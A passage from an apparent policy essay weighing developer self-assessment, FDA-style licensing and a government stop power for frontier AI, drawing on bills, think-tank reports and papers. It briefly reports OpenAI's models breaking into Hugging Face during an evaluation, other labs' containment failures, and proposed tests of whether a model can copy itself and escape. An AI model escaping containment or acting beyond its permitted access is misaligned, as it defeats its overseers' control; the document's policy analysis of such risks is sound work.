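Lyons's main example is Mythos. Anthropic discovered the danger itself, kept the model off the market, and gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, so they could strengthen their defences. No law required any of this. Lyons concludes that developers have "superior knowledge of their own models", and that concern for their reputation and sales leads them to police themselves when a mistake would be serious.

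This holds in general only if developers know things that a reviewer could not learn in a reasonable time, and act on bad news even when it costs them sales. Mythos is evidence that developers will act on bad news, though only for one company on one occasion. It is weaker evidence that they know things a reviewer could not learn, because a licensing authority could have asked for the same test results. Castro wants Congress to increase funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, which makes sense only if officials can learn something useful from testing. Castro therefore disagrees with supporters of licensing mostly about whether the officials' conclusions should bind the developer.

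Developers may also know less than the argument assumes. The San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Lyons similarly argues that even developers with full access to their models can neither predict nor eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, so a government certificate would offer "at most a false sense of security". But this unpredictability is also a reason to distrust the developer's own verdict. If nobody can tell beforehand whether a model is safe, the developer's remaining advantage is that it can watch the model after release and correct it, which helps only if people can recover from the first serious failure.

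### Harm depends on use

A drug has fixed chemistry and a stated purpose, so a trial can measure most of its risks. Lyons argues that people can give a language model an almost unlimited range of inputs, for purposes its makers never considered. An explanation of a software flaw may help an attacker or the engineer repairing it, and a reviewer examining the model before release sees neither. In an article carried by the advocacy group Encode, Chilson says there is "only so much you can do in a lab environment" to study a general-purpose technology. Carpenter and Ezell take drug-style approval seriously as an option, but they also say it may suit AI badly, partly because AI's harms are deeply uncertain.

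People who accept this argument usually want the law to control applications. Huddleston (2026), in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, proposes that the law presume entrepreneurs are free to use a general-purpose technology, and that it respond narrowly to concerns about specific applications. Koonin (2026), in the Hoover Institution working paper *Regulating AI Development*, considers it broadly feasible to regulate how people use AI within one country. Koonin is much more doubtful about regulating the development of ever more capable systems, which is a global activity.

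The argument assumes that tests before release predict little of the later damage, and that the damage happens when customers use the models. The second assumption is not always true. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, with no customer involved. According to LawAI (2026), Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also announced serious containment failures within a few weeks of OpenAI's announcement. A law that regulates applications would miss such accidents. So would a licence required only at release, unless it also covered testing and internal use.

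The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that rules about uses can be as onerous as rules about models, and often much more so. Supporters of model-based rules say these rules put the compliance work on a few developers and leave everyone who uses the models freer.

### Delay withholds benefits

Chilson begins with beta blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure. European patients could get propranolol three years before the FDA approved it in 1968, and the agency did not approve it for hypertension and angina until 1978. Chilson cites expert estimates that the delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. The public blames officials when an approved drug turns out to be harmful, but hardly anyone blames them for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting, so officials learn to be too cautious.

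The same bias could do more harm with AI. Delaying a drug affects the patients with one disease, whereas delaying a frontier model would hold up everything it might help with, such as reading scans, discovering drugs, detecting fraud and finding security flaws. Chilson says models are often released and superseded in 10 to 15 months, while a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration. Castro says safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years.

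The drug figure exaggerates the likely delay for AI, because it includes the company's own laboratory work and clinical trials as well as the agency's review. The harm from delaying an AI model depends on how long an official holds up the finished model and how much better it is than the ones people already have. A patient with no treatment loses more by waiting than a programmer who has to use last year's model for two more months. Chilson's argument about officials' incentives is stronger, because those incentives would be much the same at an AI agency.

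Some of the benefits lost to review would be defensive. Castro observes that critical systems already run on insecure code that criminals exploit without advanced AI, and would rather improve security than hold back capabilities. Castro also expects foreign developers to keep publishing open-weight models, in which case review in the United States would burden American firms without keeping similar capabilities from determined attackers. The strength of this argument depends on how far foreign models lag behind American ones. If they are six months behind and a review takes one month, attackers gain little from the delay, but a review that lasts longer than the gap gives no protection, because attackers can by then get similar capabilities from foreign models.

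A licensing authority could also permit early access for defenders, as Anthropic did when it gave selected companies, but not the public, access to Mythos. The defensive benefits are therefore a good argument for releasing a model in stages, but they don't settle who should decide when each stage begins.

### Approval favours large companies

A company has to pay for a licence application before it earns anything from the model. Lyons argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb this cost much more easily than a startup, so a licence becomes a barrier to entry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023. Lyons does not doubt that Altman is sincere about safety, but quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's quip that utilities have often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition". Licensing could also make the surviving products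 more alike, since every applicant would have to meet the same design requirements. Chilson is also concerned about university laboratories and open-source developers, which cannot hire compliance teams or survive long delays.

This argument assumes that the cost of a licence would keep out firms that could otherwise compete at the frontier. A licensing requirement with the $500 million revenue threshold that the state laws use would not apply to startups. It would matter more to a company approaching the threshold, and to a large developer that gives its models away and has little revenue from them to pay for an application. But the exemption would also let a small company with a dangerous model escape review.

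### A power to approve can be misused

Once a company needs permission to release a model, Castro writes, "technical decisions inevitably become political ones". His example is Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War over military uses of its models, which would have looked very different if the government could have held up every commercial release. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, likewise argues that an administration can demand concessions when a laboratory needs its approval to earn revenue. The first concessions might serve the public, but later ones might restrict what a model can say.

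Castro and Chilson also regard models as a form of speech, or something close to it. American law generally punishes fraud and defamation after publication rather than making authors ask permission first. Former national security officials are an exception because they must submit their books for review, and Castro notes that even this narrow requirement has led to years of disputes over delays and cuts. Chilson thinks an approval process like the one for drugs "sounds an awful lot like" an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it takes place. Chilson's cautious wording is appropriate, because a court might treat a model's answers as speech and still uphold a safety rule about releasing the model.

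Officials can restrict AI models without a licensing statute, as the administration did when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, accepts this and concludes that the informal system is "somehow worse than a formal licensing process", an unusual position for a writer at a libertarian institute. An agency set up by Congress would have to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, publish its reasons and hear appeals, and the statute would limit what it could do. Anthropic had none of these protections and negotiated in private over a decision that the government had justified with verbal evidence.

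Londoño still considers FDA-style approval "deeply flawed" and wants Congress to write something narrower. But the comparison means that opponents of licensing need to show that officials would abuse a formal power to approve more than they abuse the informal powers they already have, not just that they would sometimes abuse it.

Secrecy makes abuse of the informal powers hard to detect. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, complains that outsiders do not know who evaluates the models or by what criteria, so they cannot tell a sound decision from a favour or an act of revenge. The criticism crosses party lines, and the progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

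### Penalties reach actual harm

Under liability, a developer pays damages only if its model hurts someone, and the lawsuit also produces information about which capabilities and design choices cause injury. Lyons expects industry standards to grow out of such cases, but admits that the process is "slower and messier" than licensing. Londoño worries about official review because it is unclear whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage if the government had cleared its model.

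Liability can work this way only if victims can trace an injury to the model and prove it, and if the developer expects to pay enough that it takes more care beforehand. Both conditions are often plausible for a fraud or a leak of private data, but much less so for a catastrophe. California's maximum civil penalty for a violation is a thousandth of the property damage that the same law counts as catastrophic. Private lawsuits have no such ceiling, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, so once the possible damage exceeds its assets, further damage adds nothing to what its owners stand to lose. And no payment can repair some losses, above all deaths.

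This is the most serious objection to self-assessment, and Lyons's article does not answer it. Lyons relies on reputation to restrain developers when the stakes are high, but a company in financial trouble may value its reputation less than an early release. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the danger of catastrophic misuse justifies mandatory vetting before release, and compares AI with cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Medicines and nuclear technology fit better than cars, which are a poor example because American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards.

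### How much new law to add

Some opponents of licensing want little beyond existing law. Huddleston would first ask whether existing regulations already cover a concern. Frazier (2026), in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, would add governance only where there is a clear market failure or where legal uncertainty is preventing important development. Lyons would likewise rely on reputation and lawsuits. The R Street Institute includes New York's RAISE Act in its "AI Terrible Ten", a list of bad state AI policies, although the Act doesn't require an official to approve any model. This group generally accepts voluntary testing. Frazier and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, have proposed a "kick the tires" scheme for CAISI, according to Lawfare.

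Others want developers to disclose what they do, with penalties for those that lie or fail to report. An October report from the American Enterprise Institute, which also published Lyons's article, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In June, the Cato Institute gave a largely favourable review to the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would make large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. Cato says this forces companies to "show their work". If something goes wrong, regulators can use the documents to judge whether the company was negligent or the accident was unforeseeable.

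The bill would also require private auditors to check the documents twice a year. Developers would choose the auditors from a list of organisations licensed by CAISI. Cato fears that the companies might capture this licensing scheme, but it values private auditors as a check on officials who might invent safety problems to block a disfavoured company's model. The bill would raise CAISI's annual budget, which Sexton puts at $15 million, to $100 million. Most of the bill's main provisions, including the audits, would expire after three years.

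Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that disclosure sets no minimum level of safety. Under California's law, a company could declare that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it thinks them unimportant. The group also expects that, without outside verification, the state will act only in fairly egregious cases. The audits in the draft federal bill would address the complaint about verification, but developers would still choose their own safeguards. Disclosure can then prevent harm only if developers adopt better plans to avoid publishing a weak one or having to defend it later.

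## The case for approval before release

Proposals to license frontier AI reached the US Senate in the spring of 2023. In April Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, told senators "we need a licensing regime" for large models. One of Matheny's concerns was that companies were giving away models that others could misuse. A month later Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Altman wanted the agency to set tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape, and to be able to revoke licences. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reproduces the testimony.

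That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made a more cautious case. The paper had 24 authors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. It discussed requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. It considered licensing justified only for activities that might cause large-scale harm and that other rules could not control, and said it might be too heavy a burden for the models of 2023. It gave unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities as an example of sufficient danger. By that standard, Anthropic's findings from testing Mythos three years later strengthen the case for a licence.

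In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an AI law. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for an approval regime, only developers with programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting would have received licences under the framework. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, set out what a government could license: the data centre, the training run, the release, or all three. Microsoft might need a licence for a data centre, and OpenAI might need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Or the government could require only a licence to deploy, and grant it based on how safely the developer had trained the model.

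None of this became law. By July 2024 the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the large technology companies, considered any enforcement before market entry "a distant prospect". In 2026, Kevin Hassett's remark about drug-style approval and Sexton's memo for Third Way revived the idea. A narrower current proposal would not cover training and would apply first to the ten or twelve largest developers. An independent auditor would check each model against a standard the developer had not written, and an official could block its release.

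### One design in full

*Certified Safe* describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration within the Department of Energy. The agency's procedure follows the one the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify new types of aircraft, and it begins long before there is a finished AI model to test.

A developer first reports how much computing power it plans to use for training. If the figure is above 10^26 operations, the threshold that the three state laws also use, the project needs approval. Officials may also review a project slightly below the threshold if its design is unusual. The developer supplies the figure that determines whether it needs approval, and could lie. To catch false reports, the proposal relies on the fact that very large training runs are expensive and happen in few places, and on a duty to report large computing clusters to the government. That duty came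 from the 2023 executive order and ended when the order was revoked.

The developer then applies for permission to train. The application contains:

- a full description of the model, its training data and the way the developer plans to release it
- a timetable showing how much computing power each stage of training will use
- predictions of the model's performance at several checkpoints, with a margin of error for each
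- the safety measures for training, which must be able to cope with a somewhat more capable model than the developer expects
- proof that the data centres and other places holding the model are secure enough against theft.

A board of agency officials and independent machine-learning experts examines the application. If it is satisfied, the agency issues a training authorization.

During training, the developer tests the model at each checkpoint and compares the results with its predictions. If the model is more capable than predicted, the developer has to revise its forecasts and may have to improve security. In extreme cases, the board can halt training. This gives the developer a reason to forecast honestly, because forecasting too high means paying for unnecessary protection and forecasting too low risks a pause.

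Officials use the same months to write a "certification basis", the list of requirements that the model must meet before release, while the developer plans an experiment for each one. The FAA's equivalent lists are very specific. One rule requires an aircraft's emergency lighting to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The agency adds special conditions for unusual designs, such as the 32 it set for the Airbus A380. Writing such a list is most of the difficulty in certifying AI. *Certified Safe* does not attempt a full one, but it suggests that a model intended for the public might need a low enough rate of harmful answers on a bias test.

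Once training ends, the developer runs the experiments, using whichever techniques available to users bring out the model's worst behaviour. Officials observe some of the experiments, repeat a sample they do not disclose in advance, and may add their own private tests. They have full access to the model, including its weights. In the earlier example, where volunteers with the model did somewhat better at planning a biological weapon, the developer would have to argue that the result met a requirement agreed before the experiment. If the board was not convinced, it could ask for more experiments. The developer could also retrain the model and repeat many of the tests, or apply to release it to a smaller group of users.

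The agency approves a model by issuing a "model deployment card" that lists the permitted uses and their conditions, such as monitoring or an emergency shutdown procedure. Any other deployment is illegal, so a company with permission only to use a model internally could not sell it to the public. The approval does not need regular renewal, but the developer has to keep testing the model as new techniques appear, report harmful incidents and near misses, and tell the agency before it retrains the model to fix a safety problem. Officials inspect the company and can fine it or suspend or revoke the approval.

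### Why approval should come first

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common antibiotic, sulfanilamide, after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested it for toxicity, and it contained a poison used in antifreeze. *Certified Safe* recounts how the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the 234 gallons that remained. By then more than 100 people had died, many of them children. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

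Officials cannot recall an open-weight model after its release. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model on certain terms, and within a week people had posted them on several websites, as Anderljung and colleagues describe. A penalty after such a release may deter the next company, but it does not remove the copies people already have. The case for prior approval is weaker when customers can reach a model only through the developer's servers, since the developer can switch it off. It still applies if a single use could do enormous damage before anyone notices, for instance by helping someone make a pathogen. This is a strong reason for an outsider to examine the most dangerous models, and all open-weight models near the frontier, before release.

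Supporters also doubt that fines change the behaviour of very rich companies. The AI Now Institute argues that technology firms often treat fines as "a budget line". California's maximum penalty for a violation is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company subject to it. The EU's maximum rises with turnover and is much harder to plan for, so this argument is stronger against the state laws than against penalties in general. A company that is refused a licence loses everything it hoped to earn from the model. The institute concludes that a regulator has most influence just before a product enters the market, and finds that the FDA has been much less successful when it acts afterwards. Drug companies also know that they will need the same agency's approval for their next product.

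Competition gives developers a further reason to hurry. A company that holds back a risky model may lose customers to a rival that releases one, while much of the danger falls on people who are customers of neither. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 press report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to rush tests to meet a launch date. If every developer has to pass the same review, none falls behind its rivals by testing properly. This applies only to companies under the same law, so a developer abroad could still release first.

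The AI Now Institute's most original argument is that requiring approval would make AI developers study questions they now have little commercial reason to ask. The institute draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. To sell a drug, companies had to run trials and document them. The FDA made much of this information public, along with its own analysis, which sometimes contradicted the company's. Doctors, insurers and researchers could then use both.

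Some of those questions are about benefits. A drug company has to show that its product is both safe and effective, whereas AI policy has concentrated on harm. The institute argues that officials need evidence of a model's benefits to weigh them against its risks. The same evidence would help settle how much the public loses when a review delays a model. Opponents of licensing mostly estimate that loss by analogy with drugs.

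Carpenter and Ezell give a more complicated history of drug testing. The FDA's standards developed alongside pharmacology and statistics, and cancer researchers elsewhere in government did much to shape its system of phased trials. Approval gave companies a strong reason to use the new methods, but it did not produce all of them. Similarly, AI developers already test their models, and California makes the large ones publish summaries. Approval would add a sceptical reviewer who can ask for a better experiment before the developer earns any money from the model.

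### Where frontier AI fits poorly

Carpenter and Ezell ask what makes approval work for drugs and whether frontier AI has the same features. On their account, a regulator needs a product it can define, companies it can identify, experiments that reveal the important harms before release, and a way to find out whether companies are obeying the rules. They stress that their doubts about AI do not prove that approval is impossible.

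Deciding when a revised model needs a new licence is only one difficulty in defining the product. Customers can also train a model further or connect it to other software, and either may change how dangerous it is. The companies that make such changes often lack the information and expertise to test the result properly. Customisation also makes it harder to learn from accidents. Regulators can pool the experiences of thousands of patients with the same hip implant, but they may learn little about an original model from an accident involving a heavily customised version.

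Drug trials are informative partly because regulators know what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, and there are established ways to measure the damage and estimate how likely it is. Common side effects occur often enough in a large trial for statistics to be useful. But the harms that would justify licensing frontier AI have mostly never happened. Experts may be able to describe a harm without being able to estimate its probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, or they may fail to imagine it at all. Carpenter and Ezell compare tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

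Carpenter and Ezell regard enforcement as one of the two greatest obstacles to approval, along with the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and there is no comparable workforce for AI. Officials may be able to detect large training runs from the computing power and money involved, but this becomes harder as training gets cheaper. Developers could also move to countries with weaker rules.

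The AI Now Institute shares some of these doubts. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It thinks FDA-style review suits finished applications better than general-purpose models, whose possible harms nobody can list in advance. For general-purpose models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle systemic risk. Its account of the FDA therefore supports the idea that approval produces knowledge, but it does not show that officials could use that knowledge to license a frontier model.

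### Replies to these doubts

One reply is to license the developer instead of each model, an option that Anderljung and colleagues mention in passing. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework also leans towards licensing developers, because its conditions concern how the company manages risk. Officials would examine a developer's security, testing staff and incident record, much as bank regulators decide who may run a bank. They would not have to decide whether each update was a new product, and they could suspend the licence if standards slipped.

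If regulators license the developer instead of approving each model, the company judges the individual model itself, so this part of the regime would be self-assessment. A law could combine the two approaches by licensing the developer and requiring separate approval only for a large increase in capability or a release of open weights. Officials would then review fewer models than if every model needed approval, but someone would have to define what counts as a large increase.

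Another reply is to begin the review before release. Anderljung and colleagues point out that thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, that companies use models internally before selling them, and that companies may never sell some models because they use them to create other products. An earlier review could also cover accidents during testing, such as the escape of OpenAI's models. Earlier control has precedents. American manufacturers need a special certificate to fly experimental aircraft, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, assess security risks and accept inspections.

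Before training, however, there is no model to test, so permission to train is best understood as a check on the developer's security, precautions and forecasts. *Certified Safe* concedes that forecasting methods may miss capabilities that appear suddenly. Internal use is also hard to police. A company could secretly copy a model after a supervised training run and give it to its own engineers. *Certified Safe* lists this among the problems that need substantial further work before approval can succeed, and proposes protecting and perhaps rewarding employees who report such copying.

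Supporters' more direct answer to uncertainty is to put the burden of proof on the developer. Smith accepts that the science of testing AI is in its infancy and concludes that this makes rigorous testing more important. But officials would still have to decide what proof to accept. If no experiment can show that a model is safe, they must either refuse every application or settle for less than proof. *Certified Safe* lists writing adequate requirements and showing that a model meets them as unsolved problems. It suggests that early reviews could rely more on general principles, and that officials could add exact tests as they gain experience.

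Officials could also approve a release with conditions. Anderljung and colleagues suggest matching the terms of release to the results of a risk assessment. If the tests find no severe risk but leave real doubt, the developer could release the model while limiting who receives the weights and watching closely for new dangers. After perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, officials could relax the limits. If the tests find severe risks in some uses, the developer might have to check customers' identities and block those uses. If nobody can reduce a model's severe risks with enough confidence, the developer would not release it. This standard is more realistic than proof of safety, though conditional release works poorly for models with open weights.

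Carpenter and Ezell would expect a workable approval regime to grow out of experience with lighter rules. The first federal drug law, in 1906, let officials inspect medicines and remove them from the market, but not block new ones before sale. Congress added that power three decades later, and in 1962 it required companies to prove that their drugs work. Reporting rules for AI could similarly teach officials which tests predict harm and which companies they need to watch. But drug regulators learned partly from disasters, including the sulfanilamide deaths, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI accidents might leave a society much less able to recover and improve its rules.

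## The case for developer judgment with a government power to stop a release

A third position combines elements of the other two. The developer decides whether to release a model, but it must explain the decision, let outsiders check its work, and obey if an official or a judge tells it to stop. The law must therefore include a power to stop, meaning a power to block, restrict or withdraw a model, but it does not generally require developers to seek approval first. The European Commission has had such a power since August 2026. Several proposals would create one in the United States or Britain, though none of the American bills had become law by December.

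### The proposals

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which grew out of the draft bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that the Cato Institute reviewed in June. Obernolte, a Republican, had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. According to LawAI, Trahan cited the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities as a reason for joining him.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets duties in three tiers. Every company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model it deploys and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 72 hours. "Large" developers, which over the previous three years took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, must also publish a safety framework that meets the department's minimum requirements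 and hire an auditor every year to check that they follow it. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire an assessor licensed by the department.

This assessor would do more than an Illinois auditor, who checks a company against its own promises. It would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would report to the developer and the department at the same time, at least every six months, and would cover models the developer uses only internally. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will address any weaknesses, but would not have to wait for a favourable assessment before releasing a model.

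Anthropic set out its position in June, in its *Advanced AI Framework* and in Dario Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Quartz (2026) quotes the company's call to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation". In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and the company confirmed it was genuine (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it, and the department could then ask a federal judge to block the model.

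Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill based on a "duty of care". *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and that the government could block models it considers unsafe. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September. Stan describes a dispute over who would run the tests.

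Google has proposed a verification body that the industry would back and the federal government would oversee. The closest American precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates stockbrokers, is funded by their fees and is overseen by the SEC. Under Google's plan, one institution would do the outside checking, whereas the two bills would have evaluators compete for developers' business.

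On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in how Britain deals with AI. One is the lack of a government power to stop a release. Others include the lack of statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, and safety evidence before release. The committee can only make recommendations. In October, the government had tabled its own amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies and require them to test their models.

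Congress has made little progress with any of the American proposals. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after 23 July, when its sponsors introduced it and the House referred it to two committees. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that Cruz said in late September that his committee could take up a bill only between the November election and the new Congress. Bills not passed by early January expire. President Trump has also said that existing powers are adequate, so he might not sign a bill that did pass.

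### How each proposal would stop a model

| | Anthropic's draft | Senate negotiators' draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | Models the government considers unsafe; threshold under negotiation | Present or impending risk of harm on the same scale, from a longer list of causes |
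| Who decides | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government; details under negotiation | The commerce secretary |
| Proof | The department must convince the judge, who owes its view no deference | The developer may have to show that its precautions are reasonable | A preliminary determination for a provisional order, a written finding for a final one |
| Time limits | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours | Under negotiation | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable |
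| Challenge | The developer contests the request in court before any order | The developer can challenge the decision in federal court | A hearing at the department, then federal court once there is a final order |

The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act fast but makes it progressively harder to keep a model off the market. A provisional order can restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, where the department must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The secretary has 30 days to decide, and the provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order needs a written finding with reasons, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. Breaking an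 order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to 10 years.

A secretary could therefore hold back a model for 135 days before having to make a second finding. For the first 45 days, the developer could challenge the hold in court only on constitutional grounds. If developers replace their models every 10 to 15 months, as Neil Chilson says, 135 days is 30% to 45% of a model's commercial life. That is a serious penalty for a developer whose model turns out to be safe.

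Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, the model stays available until the department wins in court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's. The judge would also have to consider how a court order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

The three designs would treat the earlier example of ambiguous test results on biological weapons differently. Under Anthropic's draft, the department probably could not convince a judge that the results showed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could pause the release while the developer ran better tests. Under the Senate's duty of care, the department could ask the developer to prove that its safeguards were reasonable, so the ambiguity would count against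 the developer.

### Why most releases should proceed

Licensing delays every model so that officials can find the few dangerous ones. Suppose developers release 40 frontier models in a year and two are dangerous. If officials take 60 days to review each model, the 38 safe ones are delayed by a total of 2,280 days. If officials instead pause only five suspicious models for 45 days each, and the five include both dangerous ones, the three safe models are delayed by a total of 135 days. The same staff could spend eight times as many hours on each model because they would examine five instead of 40.

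This advantage disappears if one of the dangerous models is among the 35 that nobody suspected. The case for a power to stop a release therefore depends on officials having good reason to suspect a model before it does damage. The FRONTIER Act would give them the assessors' reports, incident reports and regular summaries of risk from internal use. It would also require an assessor to tell the department within seven days if new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, and the department could order an extra assessment at any time.

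A power to stop a release also suits a field in which officials do not yet know what to require. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) distinguishes broad principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, from specific rules, such as a duty to follow a named testing protocol. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting with principles, having regulators closely supervise how developers apply them, and quickly building the government's expertise. More specific rules would probably follow as officials learned which safety practices work.

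The Senate's duty of care and the FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against risks are both principles of this kind. A licensing agency would need more exact requirements, because it must tell each applicant what to prove, and *Certified Safe* leaves the problem of writing them unsolved. But principles work only if the supervisor is competent enough to question a developer's interpretation. A weak supervisor would leave the developer to decide what "safe" means, as developers do under self-assessment.

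A stop order can also avoid some of the difficulty of deciding when a revised model counts as a new one. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would cover modified versions of the model and, unless the order excludes them, later models trained largely on the original model's outputs. Officials would have to decide what counts as the same model only in the few cases where they had found a danger.

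### The trigger may come too late

The most common criticism of Anthropic's draft is that nobody could use the power in time. The Chinese journalist 陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, points out that no publicly disclosed AI accident has reached the draft's threshold. The department would therefore have to ask a judge to act on a forecast with no earlier disaster to compare it with, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. The lack of such an accident does not prove that the threshold is too high, since the power is meant for disasters that have not happened yet.

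The word "imminent" makes this harder, because a terrorist group might need months to turn a model's advice into a weapon. The harm might become imminent only after the model had given the dangerous help. The FRONTIER Act uses the same word but defines it more loosely, as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. On a natural reading, the risk must exist now but the deaths may come later. A secretary could then act against a model that gives expert help with pathogens even if nobody is known to be planning an attack. A court might read the definition more narrowly, because the section is about emergencies.

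Even a quick order would fail to contain an open-weight model if it came after release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can publish its report on a model at the moment of release, and only very large developers need a licensed assessor. A company that spent $2 billion training a model and gave the weights away could be too small to need one. The secretary could still issue an order against it, but might not learn of the danger until people had downloaded the model. The British committee sensibly treats "stronger safeguards for irreversible release" as a separate gap from the power to stop a release. Advance notice and a short waiting period for open weights would close much of this gap without requiring a licence for every model.

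Critics also doubt that the evaluators in Anthropic's draft would warn of dangers. These evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still choose their assessors, but an assessor could lose its licence for approving models with inadequate safeguards, which gives it a reason to resist a client.

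Hashim goes further and argues that Anthropic's draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would also give developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York will give them 72 hours. Anthropic had said in June that state rules should stay in place unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the company's own proposals. That condition would still let Congress replace a stricter state rule with a weaker federal one. After the criticism, the company promised to revise the wording that overrides state law. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI systems that do AI research.

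### The power may become an unwritten licence

People who worry about government power have the opposite objection. If officials can stop a model on vague grounds, a prudent developer will privately ask them before each release whether they object. It will then wait for an answer, as it would under licensing, but without a deadline, published criteria or a right of appeal. Executive Order 14409 has already had a similar effect, because developers know that officials can follow a "voluntary" review with export controls.

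The Senate's duty of care carries the greatest risk of this kind. Rozen could not establish what would count as "reasonable" precautions. If the department can demand proof at any time and has not said what proof it would accept, a company's safest course is to get the department's agreement first. The department could reduce the risk by publishing examples of adequate precautions and answering questions within a fixed time, as other agencies do for exporters and device makers.

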